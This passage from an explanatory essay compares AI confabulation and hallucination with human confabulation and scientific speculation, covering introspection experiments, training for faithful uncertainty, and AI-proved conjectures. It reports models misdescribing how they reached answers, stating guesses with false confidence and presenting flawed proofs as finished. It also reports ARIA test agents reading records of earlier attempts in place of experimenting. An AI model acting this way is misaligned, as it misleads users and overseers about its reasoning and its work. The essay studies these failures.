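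Claude gave the right answer but misdescribed how it had reached it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. The shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings may have done something similar, giving a reason that would normally explain such a choice.

Apart from the issue of belief, Haiku's account fits Bortolotti's definition well, since it misses the main causes of the answer and offers an ill-grounded explanation instead. It is also better documented than most human cases, because the researchers could trace the computation. But it raises the same doubt as the case of Bortolotti's imaginary shopper Swati, because Haiku may have interpreted "how did you get that?" as a request for a method that works, which is what most people asking about a sum would want.

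Chacón Sartori found a related gap between models' actions and explanations in practical tasks. When models chose settings for a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, they could see little of what affected the result. Their changes worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they tuned the training of another model, where they could see more of the causes, their explanations were right more often than their changes worked, by 30 points. The two results differ by 61 points, with a plausible range of 33 to 91, and two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. But the results show that a model can give a convincing explanation without acting successfully, or the reverse.

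### Can models report what is happening inside them?

A model may sometimes have access to its own states even if it gives a false account of one sum. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's state and asking the model about it. He recorded a Claude model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text to get a pattern for the idea of "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

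Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected concept at once and connected it with loudness or shouting. It hadn't yet written anything from which it could have inferred the change. With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey stresses that failure remained the norm. Even in successful trials, the models may have invented details, such as the thought feeling "overly intense".

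Later work shows that such results can mislead. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested small open models by injecting the same patterns while asking questions with obvious answers, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections pushed the models towards "yes" here too, which fully explained their apparent ability to detect a thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that open models can detect that something is unusual but often confabulate *which* concept it was. This would resemble the confabulation of patients and shoppers, who also have something real to explain but supply the wrong details.

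Other experiments rule out some simpler explanations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the visible text was the same with and without the injection. Under some prompts, the models' responses still carried information about whether there had been an injection and which concept it was. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed the activity at different positions in a fixed text and identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it places the change. At least some reports therefore depend on the state they describe, which no one has shown for Haiku's account of its addition.

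A model can also fail to report a state that affects what it does. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pattern associated with pain into a model's internal activity. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it in the activity that produced the answer. They could also train the model to name the pattern without error. Without that training, the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. When his left hand chose the shovel, P.S. also acted on information he couldn't report. Surgeons had cut the connection between the snow scene and his speech, whereas in the model the information was present where the answer formed but didn't affect the report.

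These experiments have one advantage over the human ones because researchers can set a particular internal state in a model and then ask the model about it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that nobody can do this with a person, so psychologists have to change what people see, as Johansson, Hall and colleagues did by swapping photographs of faces.

Lindsey ran roughly the reverse of that experiment. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it. When asked, the model described the word as an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, the model described it as intended. The model was evidently comparing the word with a record of its earlier activity, and altering that record changed the answer. The experiment shows that a model's account of its own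 output can depend on a real internal record, and that the account will be wrong if the record is. It doesn't show that Opus 4.1 is better than people at detecting such changes, because a stray "bread" is easier to notice than a swap between two similar faces.

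## Is human speculation different from a model's guess?

People with healthy memories also make claims that go beyond what they know. A doctor suggests a diagnosis before the test results arrive, and a physicist proposes a law that nobody has tested. Such speculation can be useful even when it is wrong, so a hallucinating model might have more in common with a speculating scientist than with a confabulating patient.

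In *Why AI Breaks Down Where Human Creativity Begins* (Mind Matters, 2025), the writer Erik J. Larson describes Ask Martin, a chatbot trained on the books, articles and speeches of the psychologist Martin Seligman. The chatbot gave a woman with a broken back sound advice about optimism, but its reply included the false claim that Seligman had worked with the Reeve Foundation. Seligman hadn't heard of the foundation until he read the reply. He called the claim a "deep falsehood".

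### The claimed asymmetry

Larson explains the error with two philosophical theories of truth. Under the correspondence theory, "The cat is on the mat" is true if the cat really is on the mat. Under the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits with other accepted truths. He argues that a language model can rely only on coherence because it can't compare its statements with the world.

*Just When Human Reason is Most Productive — AI Makes Things Up*, the second part of Larson's essay in Mind Matters, concludes that models are most likely to make things up exactly where human thinking is most productive. In Larson's view, people who go beyond established knowledge are seeking truth and often revise what they thought they knew. His example is a physicist who proposes relativity in a Newtonian world. A model, he argues, produces whatever seems most plausible given its training data, even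 when it goes beyond that data.

This compares one of the best human speculations with a routine error about somebody's career. A person who wrongly recalled that Seligman had worked for a charity wouldn't be speculating either. It would be fairer to ask people and models the same kind of question, whether about Seligman's past or an unsolved problem in physics.

The argument also involves comparing what people aim for with what models produce. Isaac Newton presumably also sought the truth in alchemy and hidden biblical prophecies, misguided pursuits that *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* discusses alongside his physics. Successful speculation often starts from a wish for coherence. Ian Leslie's newsletter The Ruffian gives the examples of Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the centrality of the sun and Faraday's Christian belief in the unity of nature.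 Einstein developed special relativity partly to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism.

### What turns a guess into speculation

"Seeking truth" is hard to observe in people or in models. But researchers can test four other features of good speculation: the speaker knows that they don't know the answer, presents the claim as a guess, has some reason for it, and is willing to check it and drop it if it's wrong.

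The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the "knowledge norm", under which you should assert something only if you know it. Suppose you have one of a million lottery tickets, and the winner has been drawn but not announced. A friend who says "Your ticket lost" is almost certainly right, but has still claimed too much. "Your ticket almost certainly lost" would be fine. Other philosophers think a justified belief is enough. A model that flatly states a birthday it never learned violates both rules.

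A guess also needs a reason. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term "abduction" for reasoning in which someone notices a surprising fact, sees that a hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and concludes that there is reason to *suspect* the hypothesis is true. A doctor reasons this way when she suspects measles because it would explain a child's rash. A birthday that a model produces at random explains nothing, so it is a poor hypothesis even if the model adds "possibly".

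Karl Popper held that science advances when people propose bold conjectures and try seriously to refute them. In his view, a conjecture can come from anywhere, even a dream, as long as it rules out something that people could observe. This is a problem for Larson's argument, because even if a model made a guess only because it sounded plausible, the guess could still be a good conjecture if somebody tests it.

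### How well do people do?

In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart tested whether people can tell what they know when they can't recall it. He asked them general-knowledge questions and, when they couldn't answer, asked whether they would recognise the answer. On a later multiple-choice test, they did better on the questions where they had this "feeling of knowing". But the feeling was far from perfect, as they sometimes failed to recognise answers they felt they knew and recognised others they felt they didn't.

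Asher Koriat later argued that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. A person asked to name the capital of Australia may quickly think of Sydney and feel sure they know the answer, even though the capital is Canberra. The feeling is therefore a poor guide on questions that lead many people to the same wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he didn't write.

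People also often lack the reasons they give. Those who received swapped photographs, for example, explained choices they hadn't made.

People also don't reliably try to refute their own guesses. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Most students announced at least one wrong rule first, often after trying only sets that fitted their own idea, such as 8, 10, 12 for "add two each time".

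### When is a wrong answer a hypothesis?

Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations and call an error stated with appropriate doubt a hypothesis. They want models to express *faithful uncertainty*, where the wording of each answer matches the model's internal uncertainty. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one.

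A model that expresses doubt can offer an uncertain answer without stating it as fact. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, so about 60 are right. If it declines all 100 questions, it avoids about 40 errors but withholds the 60 right answers. If it answers them all with suitable doubt, the user gets the right answers along with a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses, not for knowing everything.

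Yona and colleagues consider matching a model's wording to its own confidence more achievable than eliminating errors, because it doesn't require separating every right answer from every wrong one, which current models can't do. But a model that is faithful in this sense can still be confidently wrong. If it consistently answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is being faithful when it says so without any doubt. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can correct them.

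Some of the other errors can hardly be called hypotheses, even with a hedge, because calling an answer a guess doesn't supply a reason for it. A date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is useless to most people even if the model says it is guessing. Hedging is most useful when an answer has a fair chance of being right and the user can check it.

When a model hedges, it should also explain where its doubt comes from. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X", and a chatbot asked what PGGB stands for might need either reply. One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and would find constant hedging annoying. Yona and colleagues respond that a model can limit its doubt to a particular date or line of code and state the rest plainly.

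### Training a model to express its uncertainty

Current models mostly sound more certain than they are. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tried to change this with rewards. Gal Yona is also one of the authors. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who traced the history of the word "hallucination".)

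To measure faithfulness, the researchers estimate a model's internal confidence from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. They compare this with the confidence it states for each sentence. If a model states 90% confidence but only four of ten repeated answers agree, its wording is far from faithful, even if the answer is right.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a reply for faithful confidence scores, as well as for accuracy, calibration and the right format. The new method also asks the model to predict what share of its confidence scores are faithful. If F is the predicted share and G is the actual share, the quality of this self-assessment is

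Z = 1 − (F − G)²

Training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z only when a reply is more faithful than its group's average. Z rises with the accuracy of the model's prediction, so the multiplier is 1.84 if the model predicts 0.9 when the actual share is 0.5, and 2 if the prediction is perfect. The model therefore learns most from replies that were faithful and that it judged accurately.

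The researchers trained each model on 2,000 questions from one trivia collection and tested it on ten sets, including mathematics. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The last two rows show larger commercial models, which received no extra training, only a prompt to encourage faithful wording.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% |
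| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | With self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Special prompt only | 0.70 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | Special prompt only | 0.61 | 69% |

After training, the two small models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully than much more knowledgeable ones. A separate model then turned the numbers into natural phrases of doubt, with little loss of faithfulness (0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen).

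Liu and colleagues report that self-assessment improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63% for Qwen, but only by about 9% for Llama. Qwen's gain was modest on the kind of trivia used in training, at 0.75 compared with 0.85. It was much larger on unfamiliar kinds of question, where ordinary training sometimes made Qwen less faithful than before.

A model can also express its confidence faithfully when that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. After training with self-assessment, Llama's wording reflected its internal confidence better than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but that confidence predicted its accuracy less well. Liu and colleagues stress that better self-assessment doesn't replace checking the answers.

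Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to imitate doubt, such as by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Success on mathematics after training on trivia makes such a simple rule unlikely. But the model could still be using the question's wording to predict how much its answers would vary. A stronger test would change the model's internal uncertainty while keeping the question the same, then check whether the wording of its answer also changed.

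### Does a model have reasons for its guesses?

A model that gives a reason for its guess hasn't necessarily weighed the evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could pick, from pairs of rival scientific explanations, the one that reinterpreted the existing evidence. One pair set Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, and another quasicrystals against Linus Pauling's claim that they were ordinary twinned crystals.

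When the descriptions kept their original names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics showing how well each explanation fitted, it got 48% right, no better than chance. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

Some of the drop probably occurred because the model had relied on memorized outcomes of these arguments and couldn't evaluate them afresh. But the researchers had made up two of the five pairs, which had no famous history to memorize, and accuracy on those still fell from 83% to 25% without the names. The names must therefore also have helped the model interpret the explanations. The test used only one fairly small model.

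*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* suggests that a model's guesses can draw on evidence in a weaker sense. It extends the theory of missing facts from arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, to a "frontier" of claims that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. For example, a chemist might have good reason to expect that a certain compound exists, even though no one has made it yet.

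If each claim a model makes at this frontier has a 10–20% chance of being true, the model will make four to nine errors for every discovery, on average. The paper calls this ratio the "discovery–hallucination exchange rate". Restricting the model to safer claims reduces the number of errors per discovery but leads to less ambitious science.

The researchers tested the theory by training two open models on materials in a November 2024 database and asking them for the formulas of materials that first appeared in a later version. The models found more of these later materials when more of their training examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once. This effect remained when the researchers held the total number of different combinations constant. In a further test on unseen materials from the original database, one of the models produced more discoveries and more hallucinations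 as the share of one-off combinations rose.

These were easier than real discoveries, since the prompt gave the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure. But they are still evidence against Larson's asymmetry, because the same tendency to go beyond the training data produced both true and false answers, much as speculation does in people.

### Proofs of open conjectures

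Mathematics provides stronger evidence. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. If the conjecture is true, then for many practical problems no efficient method can do even slightly better than a standard technique, unless all problems in a very broad class are easy.

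Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she found the paper horribly written but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, and this one was not one of the two she named as familiar. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

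In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it could consult a suitable source of classical answers. OpenAI's model showed that it could, though most researchers had predicted the opposite. In May, another OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called that result innovative because it drew on a distant branch of mathematics.

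These results refute the broad form of Larson's 2025 claim. Models can now reach truths beyond established knowledge, including some that experts considered unlikely.

Larson could reply that mathematics is a special case, because a proof has to be consistent with axioms, not with observations of the world. This does limit what the proofs show. But his argument conflates two kinds of coherence, fitting the patterns in existing text and following logically from agreed assumptions. A proof that overturns what experts believed follows from those assumptions even though it fits the existing text poorly.

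### How much depends on checking?

The same release also contained errors. A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the release's theory results, quotes OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean version "could have issues". Evidently, a model that can prove a famous conjecture can also present a flawed proof as finished.

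A check separates human speculation from a model's guess. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, however convincing or badly written the paper is. A person must still confirm that the Lean version states the same theorem as the paper. The mathematician Johan Commelin told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some versions appeared to prove weaker statements or only part of a result. Three days after the release, OpenAI had Lean versions for about 42% of the papers.

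The successes also came from a much larger number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the results into 372 groups. It would help to know whether the model usually reported failure on the rest, which would mean it could recognise the limits of its own reasoning, or usually produced convincing false proofs that people and programs had to catch.

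A model can also do more work before it replies when it attempts a proof than when it answers a question about a birthday. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. In that time a model can test special cases, find a contradiction and abandon an approach. Reasoning can't recover a birthday that the model never learned. A brilliant mathematician couldn't work out a stranger's birthday either, but would be much more likely to say so.

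Science also relies on colleagues to check a person's speculation. They repeat experiments, look for mistakes, and often reject a theory long before its inventor does. So a human discovery differs from a model's hallucination partly because it survived these checks, while the hallucination went straight to a user. Nobody checked Ask Martin's claim about the Reeve Foundation until Seligman read it.

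Larson is right that a model working only from its parameters can't observe or experiment. But many current systems can use tools, run programs and learn from the results. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, put such systems in simulated worlds and asked them to discover hidden rules. In early runs, some tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of experimenting. This was a sensible way to get the answer, but it means a correct answer alone doesn't show that a model tested its guesses.

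A model trained only on old text could test Larson's own example. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model whose knowledge stops in 1930, and proposes asking such models to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.
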